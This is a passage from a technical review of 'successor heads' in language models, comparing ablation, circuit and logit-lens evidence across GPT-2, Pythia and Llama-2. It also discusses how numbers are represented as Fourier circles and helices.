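This is consistent with the 2023 search by Gould, Ho and colleagues, in which 9.1 was the only head to rank the right month above the other eleven on all but one prompt. A head can rank "March" above every other month and still rank "third" above "March". It does mean that, for months, something else in the model has to turn a preference for third place into a preference for the word "March", or at least keep the model from predicting "third".

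### Head 9.1 or MLP 9

Lan and colleagues think that MLP 9 is largely responsible for finding the next element, and that head 9.1 may only be boosting the information or acting as a backup. *Successor Heads* attributes this step to the head. The evidence for the MLP is the large drops in the table and the logit lens results. On 1,531 of the 1,536 numeral prompts, the lens showed the last element of the prompt as the model's top token at some point before the end of layer 9, and the next element from then on. The same pattern appeared on 97 per cent of month prompts and 91 per cent of number-word prompts.

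The lens results are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper's tables give one reading per layer, taken after the MLP. In GPT-2, a layer's attention heads write to the residual stream before its MLP reads from it, so the change from the layer 8 reading to the layer 9 reading includes what both head 9.1 and MLP 9 added.

The tables also show that the correct answer already ranked near the top before layer 9. In a prompt with the elements 2, 3, 4 and 5, the top tokens after layer 8 were "5", "6" and "4", so layer 9 only had to move "6" from second to first. For "May June July August", "September" ranked first after layer 6, dropped, and returned to first after layer 9. In the few prompts that broke the pattern, the correct answer often appeared a layer early. For "six seven eight nine", however, it appeared as "10" after layer 9 and as "ten" only after layer 11.

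The drops are also hard to interpret because a component can increase the logit difference by lowering the last element's logit without raising the next element's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "April" leads "May" by 2 logits before layer 9. Head 9.1 adds 1.5 to "May" and MLP 9 subtracts 1 from "April", so "May" ends up ahead by 0.5. Removing the MLP would then make the model prefer "April", and the lens would show the switch at layer 9, although only the head had promoted "May". There is some reason to suspect this happens, since Gould, Ho and colleagues noticed in 2023 that MLP 9 appeared to undo some of the copying of the current weekday.

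The evidence for head 9.1 also has gaps. Its weights show that it can produce a successor, but the model may not depend on it, and the 8.8 per cent drop on numerals suggests that it often doesn't. The tuned-lens test in *Successor Heads* shows only that the successor step happens after the first layer, which doesn't favour either account.

The finding that L12H0 helps with succession mainly by a direct route comes from Pythia-1.4B. Each layer of that model runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, so the layer 12 MLP cannot receive L12H0's output. In GPT-2 Small, MLP 9 can receive the output of head 9.1, so the two models may really divide the task between heads and MLPs differently.

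The simplest way to distinguish between the readings is to apply the logit lens inside layer 9, after the heads and before the MLP. If "May" is already ahead there, the MLP did not produce it. Another way is to measure MLP 9's direct effects on "May" and "April" separately.

A third experiment would test whether MLP 9 uses head 9.1's output. On a prompt that ends with April, the researchers could replace 9.1's output, in MLP 9's input only, with its output on a prompt that ends with August. If MLP 9 starts to promote "September", it is using the head's output. If it still promotes "May", it is finding the successor from information supplied by other heads, such as 7.11. The result could easily differ between numerals and months, because 9.1 treats them so differently.

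One result in the paper limits the case that MLP 9 is enough on its own. The model was reduced to a circuit that earlier work found for identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. That circuit contains every MLP, including MLP 9, but none of heads 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. Its performance was below zero on all three sequence tasks, meaning the model preferred the last element to the next one. MLP 9 needs input from some of those heads, though this does not show that it needs 9.1 in particular.

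### Head 9.1 in the greater-than circuit

The earlier paper *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) found a direct connection from head 9.1 to MLP 9 on a related task. GPT-2 Small was given sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is a sensible continuation. The model put 81.7 percentage points more probability on endings above the start year's last two digits than on the rest.

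To find the components responsible, they used path patching, which changes one component's output only along a chosen route through the model. They replaced that output with the one the component produces for the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, and the drop in the model's performance shows how much the route matters.

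The circuit includes head 9.1, the only attention head that stood out alongside MLPs 8 to 11 for its direct effect on the output. Head 9.1 also works through MLP 9. Six other heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11) feed MLP 8. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the model kept 89.5 per cent of its performance.

Four of these seven heads, 9.1, 8.8, 8.11 and 7.10, also appear in at least one of the sequence circuits that Lan and colleagues later found by a different method. Those circuits together contain 23 of the model's 144 heads, so about one of the seven would be expected to appear in them by chance. The overlap is greater for prompts that are themselves lists of years, such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", where YY stands for the last two digits of the latest year. The greater-than circuit recovered only 68 per cent of performance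 on these prompts until Hanna and colleagues added MLP 7 and two heads, 6.1 and 7.11. Both heads are in the sequence circuits, and 7.11 is the head that carries sequence information to the last position.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the heads pass on the start year and that the MLPs work out which years are greater. The logit lens on the heads' outputs showed a spike at the start year, "32" in the example, but they plotted this for one head in layer 7 and one in layer 8, not for 9.1. Head 9.1 scores 87 per cent on turning numerals into their successors, so it would be expected to favour "33" and above. That would help with this task, as would its greater-than bias, and it would mean the head does more than pass on the start year.

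MLP 9's output favoured exactly the years above the start year. Altering its direct effect on the model's output reduced performance by 28 per cent, and altering its effect through later MLPs reduced it by 32 per cent. For MLP 10, which acted mainly through its direct effect, the reductions were 56 and 16 per cent.

They found that no single neuron in MLP 10 computed greater-than. A neuron always pushes the same output tokens up or down, with varying strength, so it cannot favour the years after 32 in one sentence and those after 71 in another. The ten most important neurons together roughly produced the right pattern. An MLP that found successors would have to combine neurons in a similar way. Studying MLP 9 neuron by neuron on the month prompts could show whether it does this.

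The circuit also activates on prompts where it shouldn't. For "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 Small still favours years after 32, through the same components. When the years in a list go up by two, as in "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", the model often adds one to the last year instead. Hanna and colleagues found that tasks on which the model failed in this way relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs, although the behaviour looks like that of a successor head.

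### Head 20.17 in Llama-2-7B

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, and Lan and colleagues used a simpler procedure for it. The prompts contained only the sequence. The numerals stopped at 9 because the model's tokenizer splits 10, 11 and 12 into separate digits. The researchers made a single sweep from the last layer to the first, which left circuits of 80 to 100 components. Unlike GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B needed most of its MLPs, so none stands out the way MLP 9 does in the smaller model.

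Three heads mattered for every task. Head 5.25 attends among sequence members only if they are in order, as head 4.4 does in GPT-2 Small. The role of head 16.0 is unclear. Head 20.17 attends strongly only to the latest element and is the counterpart of head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small.

| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 29.2% | 21.3% | 12.9% |
| 16.0 | 27.0% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
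| 20.17 | 56.8% | 40.0% | 27.3% |

In Llama-2, removing head 20.17 caused the largest drop in performance on every task. These drops were measured within the pruned circuits and may be smaller in the full model. In GPT-2 Small, removing head 9.1 had four times as large an effect on numerals in the pruned circuit as in the full model. The paper gives no full-model figures for Llama-2.

Head 20.17 had a successor score of 33.3 per cent, against an average of 0.46 per cent, and was one of only twelve heads in the model with a successor among its favoured tokens. *Successor Heads* sets the cut-off for a successor head at 50 per cent, but it uses a different test, so that cut-off does not apply to this score.

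The researchers also found the head when they pruned the model on sequences with larger steps, such as "2 4 6". A head that only mapped each number to its successor would give the wrong answer there. This head may help by favouring larger numbers in general or by supplying the latest element for other components to use. Another head, 6.11, was especially important for these sequences.

### Removing 80 to 90 heads at once

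To see whether the circuits matter for other mathematical tasks, Lan and colleagues removed all the heads in one of Llama-2's circuits, about 80 to 90, by setting their outputs to zero. They counted how many of 50 prompts the model then got wrong. For comparison, they did the same with 50 random sets of 100 heads and averaged the results.

| Prompts | Numerals set | Number-words set | Months set | 100 random heads |
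|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
| Steps of 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |
| Steps of 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Steps of 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Steps of 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 32.8% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |
| One-digit addition | 62% | 46% | 92% | 15.6% |
| One-digit subtraction | 72% | 46% | 74% | 12.4% |

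They take this as a sign that continuing a sequence, adding and subtracting share circuits. The differences from the random sets are large, but they are not enough to show that the tasks are calculated the same way. To complete "2 4 6" or "27 + 15 =", a model has to read numbers, bring them to the last position and produce another number. Heads that do this general work would be in the sequence circuits, and removing them would break addition even if the model added and counted by separate methods.

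The table suggests that the damage is partly of this general kind. Removing the months set destroyed 92 per cent of one-digit additions, while removing the numerals set destroyed only 62 per cent. If addition depended on the part of the circuit that handles numbers, removing the numerals set should have done more damage. The top rows are also nearly identical across the columns, even though only 16 heads belong to all three sets.

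The experiment lacks a comparison task unrelated to numbers or order, such as naming a country's capital. If removing the same 86 heads also ruined performance on that task, the loss on sums would be weak evidence that the heads matter specifically for arithmetic. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a check for a related model, Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five heads selected for their effect on school mathematics problems cut performance on arithmetic by 60 per cent and on general tasks by 1 per cent. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results (55 and 1 per cent), and removing five random heads barely changed arithmetic performance. This makes it plausible that a small set of heads can matter specifically for arithmetic, although the study does not show that these heads have anything to do with succession.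 Zeros and averages might also give different results for 86 heads, because zeroing that many changes far more of the input to later layers.

The Llama-2 table reports only an average over 50 random sets of heads, which can hide large differences between sets. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of language models that process speech, drew five random sets of 29 heads, matched by layer to the heads under study, and their scores on one measure of the model's behaviour ranged from 0.008 to 0.650. The Llama-2 sets were also not matched by layer, and Xu (2026) found in OLMo that removing heads from some layers does much more damage than removing heads from others.

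Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used GPT-2 Small to test how reliable single-head removals are. A common mistake is to zero heads after the step that mixes the outputs of a layer's heads. The results of doing this had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of removing heads correctly, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Lan and colleagues probably avoided this error, because they used TransformerLens, a library that keeps each head's output separate. Huang also warns that a measure should stay clear of its highest and lowest possible values, and this does apply to their work. Because removing any of the three sets ruins the model's answers on between 96 and 100 per cent of the prompts, the count can't show which set matters more, or whether removing any of them does more than break the model.

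Removing fewer heads avoids much of this problem. Lan and colleagues also deleted only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 and asked Llama-2 questions such as "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?" On 43 prompts that the intact model had answered correctly, the altered model failed on 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when three random heads were deleted instead. For questions about a date some days ahead, the figures were 24 and 9 per cent. The errors were often small, such as 12 September instead of 14 September. The researchers call these results relatively weak evidence, partly because deleting any three heads did some harm, but deleting three heads gives better evidence about the successor head than deleting 86 does. The model could still answer the month questions when only one of the three heads was missing, so 20.17 alone is not necessary for them.

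## Comparing successor heads across models

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. *Successor Heads* claims that successor heads also form in other models with 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters, including members of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families.

Gould, Ong and colleagues offered this as evidence for a weak form of universality. Universality is the hypothesis that neural networks of different designs and sizes form the same internal representations. They took the weak version from a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda of small networks trained on group operations. In that version, networks arrive at similar kinds of solution but differ in the details, whereas in the strong version every network learns the same features and circuits. Successor heads could fit the weak version even if they sat in different layers and varied in number, but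 the hypothesis becomes hard to test if it also allows some models to have none.

Whether representations recur across models affects what researchers choose to study. If they do recur, work on small models is a good way to learn about large ones. If they don't, researchers need methods that work directly on the largest models.

### Scores from model to model

*Successor Heads* plots the best score in each model but doesn't give the values, so this comparison relies on the few scores stated in the text of that paper and others. The three groups that published scores also defined success differently.

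| Model | Top head | Score | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | L12H0 | above 50%, eight times the runner-up | successor ranks first in its own sequence |
| GPT-2 Large | not named | not above 50% | successor ranks first in its own sequence |
| 18-layer model (Ameisen and Batson) | not named | about 80%, with a second head at about 60% | successor ranks first among all the ordinal tokens tested |
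| GPT-2 Small | 9.1 | 87% on numerals, 91% on number words | successor is in the head's top five tokens |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.17 | 33% | successor is in the head's top five tokens |

The studies also give the head different inputs. *Successor Heads* uses the output of MLP0 alone, while Lan and colleagues, as well as Ameisen and Batson, use the residual stream just after MLP0.

GPT-2 Large is the clearest exception to the claim. It has no head above the threshold, although GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, smaller and larger versions of the same design, both have successor heads. Size alone evidently does not determine whether a model has one. The paper describes GPT-2 Large as "a randomly selected model without a successor head", which implies that other models in the plot also fell short.

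GPT-2 Large may be less of an exception than it seems. As in Pythia-1.4B, its high successor scores are concentrated in a few heads. If its best head scored 0.45, the model would differ from its neighbours mainly by falling below a conventional cut-off. If that head scored 0.1, the model would have to continue sequences in some other way, perhaps through its MLPs. Publishing the scores would show which is closer to the truth.

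The heads' positions also vary. L12H0 is in the thirteenth of Pythia-1.4B's 24 layers, head 9.1 is in the tenth of GPT-2 Small's 12, and head 20.17 is in the twenty-first of Llama-2-7B's 32. All three are in the middle or later layers, but a researcher could not precisely predict the position in one model from that in another.

### Models that split numbers into digits

The succession dataset includes the numerals from 1 to 200. In Pythia and GPT-2, most of these numerals are single tokens, both with and without a leading space, so they could supply up to about 400 of the dataset's 1,041 tokens. Llama-2's tokenizer splits every number above 9 into digits. *Successor Heads* uses only the members of each sequence that are in a model's vocabulary and does not discuss how this affects Llama-2's score.

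Llama-2 has only eight numeral steps that begin and end with a single token, from "1" to "2" up to "8" to "9", so nearly all of its score must come from words and letters. A Pythia head can gain many points by handling numerals well, but a Llama-2 head that handled only numerals would fail the test by a wide margin. Scores from the two models therefore aren't directly comparable, because a Llama-2 head can pass only by handling the more varied part of the list.

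Splitting numbers into digits also changes what the head has to do in real text. To continue a list from 18 to 19, Pythia can produce the successor in one step. Llama-2 has to write "1", copying the first digit, and then "9", the successor of the second. To get from 19 to 20, it has to write "2", the successor of the first digit, and then "0". Some component therefore has to detect the final 9 before the model writes the first digit. The weights test covers one token at a time, so it cannot show how Llama-2 does this.

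### Roman numerals and last-digit features elsewhere

Gould, Ong and colleagues also scored successor heads on Roman numerals in all the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released, the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, and Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B. The Pythia heads all scored high. Results for the other models varied, and Llama-7B did poorly.

A head that scores low here may still compute "next" in a general way. The researchers didn't train the head, so Roman numerals were not new to it in the way that unseen data are new to a probe. The score shows only whether the model's own training led the head to cover Roman numerals as well. Some numerals are also letters, which makes the score harder to interpret. A head that treats "V" as a letter would favour "W", which is not among the Roman numerals in the test. Whether it passed would then depend on how it ranked "VI" against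 the other candidates, and that ranking might be almost arbitrary.

The evidence for mod-10 features covers fewer models than the evidence for the heads. The researchers repeated the autoencoder analysis on Pythia-2.8B and on celebrimbor-gpt2-medium-x81, a retrained version of GPT-2 medium, and again found bands of tokens with the same last digit. They kept the autoencoder settings chosen for Pythia-1.4B rather than tuning them until the pattern appeared.

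The paper's conclusion nevertheless goes further, describing similar mod-10 features "in all cases". The published evidence covers three models from two families, neither of them Llama. A probe, a neuron analysis and edits support the result in Pythia-1.4B, but the evidence for the other two models consists only of plots. Levy and Geva's later work on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B makes it plausible that last-digit information is common, but they did not test whether a successor head uses it.

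### When the heads appear in training

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. *Successor Heads* tracks the best successor score across the checkpoints of several Pythia models, the smallest with 70 million parameters, and of a GPT-2 medium trained by Stanford researchers. The scores rise during training, but the paper reports no phase change like the one earlier work found for induction heads, which form abruptly early in training. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by finding its previous occurrence and copying what came next.

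Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the timing in more detail. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on the greater-than task, in which the model must predict a year later than the one in the prompt. They then scored the circuit's attention heads for succession and summed the scores.

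Induction heads appeared in most models after about two billion tokens, which is less than 1 per cent of training. Greater-than behaviour followed immediately, and successor heads emerged at around the same time. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the greater-than task at roughly the same rate.

This is compatible with the earlier finding of no phase change. Two billion tokens correspond to about 950 training steps, and Pythia's saved checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000 and then to step 2,000. With so few checkpoints, a sudden rise would look similar to a quick one. The two studies also measured different things. Tigges and colleagues counted only heads in the circuit for one task, and they warn that circuits from before a model can do the task generally mean little. Part of the rise in their measure may come from the circuit forming rather than from changes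 in the heads.

The successor measure later fell, although performance on the greater-than task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that late in training, fewer heads may perform succession, each with more influence on the output. In Pythia-160M, head 5.9 was the main successor head for most of training but lost the role near the end, just as head 11.0, in the final layer, took it over. They leave open how the role moves from one head to another.

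This result means that which head counts as a model's successor head can depend on when training stopped. It fits weak universality well, since the function stayed the same while the component that performed it changed. However, the Pythia models share a design and a training set, and the similar timing could come from the data. If numbered lists and dates are equally common in every model's training data, each model may learn to continue them after a similar amount of text.

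### Heads chosen by attention

Xu's June 2026 preprint seems at first to be evidence against recurrence. Two of its three models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers trained on different text. The third, OLMoE 1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only eight.

The models had to continue 118 sequences of five items, such as "Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday". The sequences came from days, months, the words "first" to "tenth" and the numbers 1 to 99. Xu used only items that are single tokens in all three models, so no number was split into digits. Counting the possible starting points gives 7 sequences of days, 12 of months, 5 of ordinal words and 94 of numbers. A model that continued only the number sequences correctly would therefore score about 80 per cent.

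For each model, Xu simultaneously mean-ablated the five heads in which the last position attended most to itself relative to other positions. As a control, Xu removed five other heads chosen at random from the same layers, with one random draw in the first version of the control and ten in the second.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
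| Points lost without the top five candidates | 38.1 | 80.5 | 1.7 |
| Points lost without five random heads, one draw | 3.4 | 40.7 | 43 |
| Points lost without five random heads, mean and standard deviation of ten draws | 21.0 ± 29.5 | 57.5 ± 18.1 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |
| Points lost without the previous-token heads | 28.0 | not given | 57.6 |

Removing the candidates reduced OLMo's accuracy to zero, lowered Pythia's by 38 points and lost OLMoE only two sequences out of 118 (second row). The controls greatly weaken the evidence that the candidates are essential in OLMo and important in Pythia. In Pythia, the ten random draws ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of one, so the loss of 38 is well within that spread. With only the first draw as a control, the candidates would have seemed about eleven times as important as random heads, but with all ten the ratio is 1.8.

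Xu counts a group of heads as a primary cause only if removing it does at least three times as much damage as removing random heads, and treats results within about one standard deviation of the random average as null. By this standard, the Pythia candidates have no specific effect. The OLMo candidates did 1.4 times as much damage as random heads, so they are not a primary cause either. The preprint's summary table still lists both groups as the main finding for their models. Xu acknowledges that the comparison is weak for OLMo, where all five candidates are in the first layer. Heads there process the raw input, so removing almost any five does serious damage.

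The most striking loss, 58 points, came from removing the eight previous-token heads that Xu identified in OLMoE. These heads attend mainly to the token just before the current one, which in a list is the item before the latest one. They may help the model detect that the items are in order, as head 7.11 appears to do in GPT-2 Small, while other components produce the next item. Xu reports that the random control for these heads was clean, but the table of ten-draw controls does not include them.

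Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on previous-token heads. On the greater-than task and a task about which person lives in which city, removing these heads from OLMoE also did more damage than removing the task-specific candidates. But on a fourth task, identifying who receives an object, removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points. The evidence for the proposal comes from one mixture-of-experts model, and Xu names others, including Mixtral and DBRX, where tests could refute it.

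### Attention and output

These results are weak evidence against *Successor Heads*, because the 2023 definition depends only on what a head writes, and Xu did not check what the selected heads write. A head that attends to "Friday" could copy it, write that it is a weekday, or write something unrelated to sequences.

Xu's ranking also gives high places to some heads that barely show the intended pattern. The top candidate in Pythia, L3H5, attended mostly to the previous token. It ranked first because the remaining positions received so little attention that the 7 per cent on the current token looked large by comparison. Two of Pythia's other four candidates, L8H5 and L7H0, are also among the five heads that Xu selected for the greater-than task, and L7H0 is a strong induction head. These two look more like general-purpose heads than successor heads.

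Conversely, a search based on attention alone could easily have missed head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small, a successor head that attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

A direct comparison would take little work. *Successor Heads* reports high Roman numeral scores for the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, so Pythia 1B very probably has a head that passes the weights test. Researchers could find that head, check whether it is among Xu's five candidates, and measure the effect of removing only that head on the same 118 sequences. The same test would work on OLMo. It should also work on OLMoE, because its first feed-forward layer still produces one vector for each token when it receives only that token's embedding.

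A similar ambiguity appears in work on counting. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (September 2026), Shan, Hu and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to count letters in scrambled Shakespeare by listing each occurrence before giving the total. They use "successor-like" for an attention pattern in which a head attends from each listed letter to the separator just before it. Removing the head with the strongest such pattern cut the accuracy of the final count from 95 to 45 per cent, while removing other heads from the same layer left it between 79 and 94 per cent.

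Shan and colleagues state that the label describes only the attention and does not assume that the head increments anything. It also describes a different attention pattern from Xu's, because their heads attend to the previous token, while Xu ranks heads higher for attending to the current one. Neither result changes the number of models known to have successor heads in the 2023 sense.

### Newer models

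A search of preprints in October 2026 found no successor score for Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen or any later family. Xu names Llama and Qwen models among those that future work should cover. Related studies of these families cover other tasks. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examines two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B on bracket nesting depth, Python indentation depth, the position of a cell in a table and the number of digits in a number, but none of these tasks requires the model to produce the next element of a sequence.

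The evidence that successor heads recur across models therefore comes mainly from models released by 2023. Llama 3 would be a good newer model to test first, because its tokenizer keeps every number up to 999 whole, so the test could include all the numerals in that range that Llama-2's tokenizer splits.

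## Circles and periods in number representations

The mod-10 features treat the ten last digits as ten separate directions. Numbers can also be described as points on circles, where moving from any number to the next is a rotation by the same angle. In 2023, the people who found the successor head in GPT-2 Small asked whether its OV matrix might act as a rotation. Researchers have since found circles for numbers, weekdays and months in many models. These circles make a rotation possible, but they don't show that a successor head performs one.

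### One step as a turn

A Fourier feature with period T represents the number n as a point on a circle:

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

The point returns to the same place every T numbers. With period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so a number's position on the circle depends only on its last digit. With period 2, the circle reduces to two opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

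Adding one turns the point through the angle θ = 2π/T. If the old point is (x, y), the new one is

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

The coefficients don't depend on n, so the matrix that takes 7 to 8 also takes 52 to 53. An OV matrix could rotate several circles at once, each by its own angle. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 would need only seven of the 128 dimensions of a head in Pythia-1.4B.

Take n = 7. It sits at 180° on the circle with period 2, at 144° on the circle with period 5 and at 252° on the circle with period 10. One step adds 180°, 72° and 36°, which gives 0°, 216° and 288°, the positions of 8. If the unembedding places output tokens on matching circles, the logit of a candidate m is the sum, over the periods, of

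cos 2π(8 − m)/T

| Candidate m | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | Sum | Sum with T = 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.81 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.05 |

The three short periods determine the last digit but don't distinguish 8 from 18. Period 100 does, but 8 leads 18 by only 0.19, compared with almost 2.9 over 9. A model that computes this way should therefore be off by ten more often than by one.

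### Ten directions or one circle

A single circle with period 10 is a blurred record of the last digit. When it points at 8, it also gives 7 and 9 about 81 per cent of the top score. Ten separate features need not have this blur, but adding shorter periods removes it. For a difference d between two last digits, the sum

2 cos 36°d + 2 cos 72°d + 2 cos 108°d + 2 cos 144°d + cos 180°d

is 9 when d is 0 and −1 for every other digit. These terms have periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Ten equally distinct directions are therefore the same thing as five periods in the right proportions, and a matrix that moves each digit's direction to the next one is a set of rotations.

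The finding that f2 favours 3, 13 and 23 fits both a single circle with period 10 and ten equally distinct features, but the two would produce different angles between the features. On the circle, f2 and f3 would be 36° apart, and f2 and f7 would point in opposite directions. Ten equally distinct features would all be about 96° apart once their average is subtracted. Measuring the angles among f0 to f9 would show which pattern Pythia-1.4B is closer to.

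The ten features may also be parts of a single circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) attributes this kind of splitting to the penalty on active features, which favours many features that point in similar directions over two that span the circle's plane.

### Is a successor head a rotation?

*Successor Heads* showed what L12H0 writes for each last-digit feature but did not report a test of whether the OV matrix rotates circles. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no such test for any successor head, so the rotation remains a hypothesis.

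A fairly easy test would be to fit circles to the MLP0 outputs and to the unembedding, pass the MLP0 circles through the OV matrix and measure how far each one turns. A successor head should turn the period-10 circle by 36° and the period-5 circle by 72°. A copying head, such as 10.3 in GPT-2 Small, should turn both by about 0°.

If the head reads a circle and gets every successor right on the matching output circle, it must be rotating the circle, because no other linear map sends every point on a circle to the next. It is uncertain whether the head relies on circles at all, since it could instead read something specific to each number.

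The head's preference for later elements is also evidence against a pure rotation. In the table's formula, 7 and 9 get equal scores when the answer is 8, because the cosine is the same in both directions. A real successor head would tend to favour 9.

A small change to the rotation would produce this preference. Suppose the head turns the short circles by one step but the circle with period 100 by five. For the input 35, the short circles then give a last digit of 6 and the long circle gives 40. The nearest number to 40 that ends in 6 is 36, so the answer is still right. If the last digit in the input is changed to 3 while the long circle still represents 35, the head should favour 44 over 34, because both end in 4 and 44 is closer to 40.

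Gould, Ong and colleagues saw this error when they edited 35 to end in 3 and the head's answer was ten too high. If the head had turned the long circle by exactly one step, the circle would have pointed at 36, and the top answer would have been 34. The match is suggestive, but other ways of favouring larger numbers would give the same error, and nobody has measured the long circle in this head.

### Base-ten periods in real models

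The evidence for the periods themselves is much stronger. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods, to GPT-2 XL's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520. Periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. These are four of the five periods that ten separate digit features would need.

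Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on addition to 99.7 per cent accuracy. They removed either the components with short periods (about ten or less) or those with long periods from its layers' outputs.

| Accuracy after removal | From attention layers | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods removed | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods removed | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

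Attention mostly supplied the last digit of the answer, and the MLPs mostly supplied its rough size. Without the long-period components in the MLPs, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. A successor head that works mainly on last digits would fit this pattern, although its greater-than bias means it also carries some information about size. The task was addition, and the researchers did not examine individual heads.

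The periods come from pre-training. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on addition from random weights, and it reached only 54 per cent accuracy. With frozen embeddings from the pre-trained model, it reached 100 per cent for all five random seeds.

Models' mistakes also fit the narrow gap between 8 and 18 in the worked example. When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got a sum wrong, it was off by a multiple of ten 93 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its errors affected a single digit of the answer, often one other than the last.

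#### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a straight line for a number's size. They call the result a helix because a point that moves around a circle and along a line at the same time traces a spiral. The helix has periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so it describes every number up to 99 with nine quantities. They found it in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B, a larger relative of the model that contains L12H0.

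To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with a helix reconstruction of the correct number's vector. The logit of the correct answer rose by 7.21 with the helix and 8.34 with the real vector. A reconstruction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gave 6.13, and a polynomial curve gave 3.09. The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks, including dividing by five and dropping the remainder, so it doesn't capture everything the model stores about a number.

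The helix fitted much better after the first layer than at the embedding, which is consistent with MLP0's importance for successor heads. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation jumps at 100, which suggests the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A single rotation might therefore work on either side of 100 but fail on the step from 99 to 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by turning the helix, a method that researchers call the Clock algorithm. To add b to a, it has to turn each circle by an angle that depends on b:

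cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Here a and b are the angles of the two numbers. The formula multiplies a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other, which a fixed matrix can't do. In GPT-J, attention heads mainly carried the two numbers to the last position, and MLPs 14 to 18 combined them. In succession, the second number is always one, so cos b and sin b are constants that can be built into the weights of a single matrix. This explains why a single attention head could find the next number even if adding two arbitrary numbers takes MLPs.

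#### Two versions of the tens circle

Levy and Geva describe a different code, with a separate circle for each decimal digit. The position on their tens-digit circle stays the same from 20 to 29 and moves 36° when the number reaches 30, whereas the position on a circle with period 100 moves 3.6° at every step.

A successor head can handle every step on the smooth circle with one rotation, including 29 to 30. On the stepped circle, it has to advance the tens digit only when the last digit is 9. No single linear map of the two circles can do this exactly, because the new tens digit depends on both old digits.

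A probe could read every tens digit correctly from a smooth circle, so probe accuracy doesn't show which version a model uses. The angle on a smooth circle changes by 32.4° within each block of ten. If the probe shifts its reading by half of that, the reading is never more than 16.2° from the position for the correct tens digit, and the boundary with the next digit is 18° from that position. Plotting the angles for 20 to 29 would show whether they bunch together or spread out.

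#### A period without a usable digit

Fu and colleagues found a strong period-10 signal in an LSTM, but the last digits could not be read from it. They prove that such a signal is necessary for a linear probe to read the last digit, but not sufficient. In the simplest version of their example, each number is represented by the sum of its last digit and its tens digit. The last digit still produces a period-10 pattern, but 37, 46 and 55 are all represented as 10, so no probe can tell them apart.

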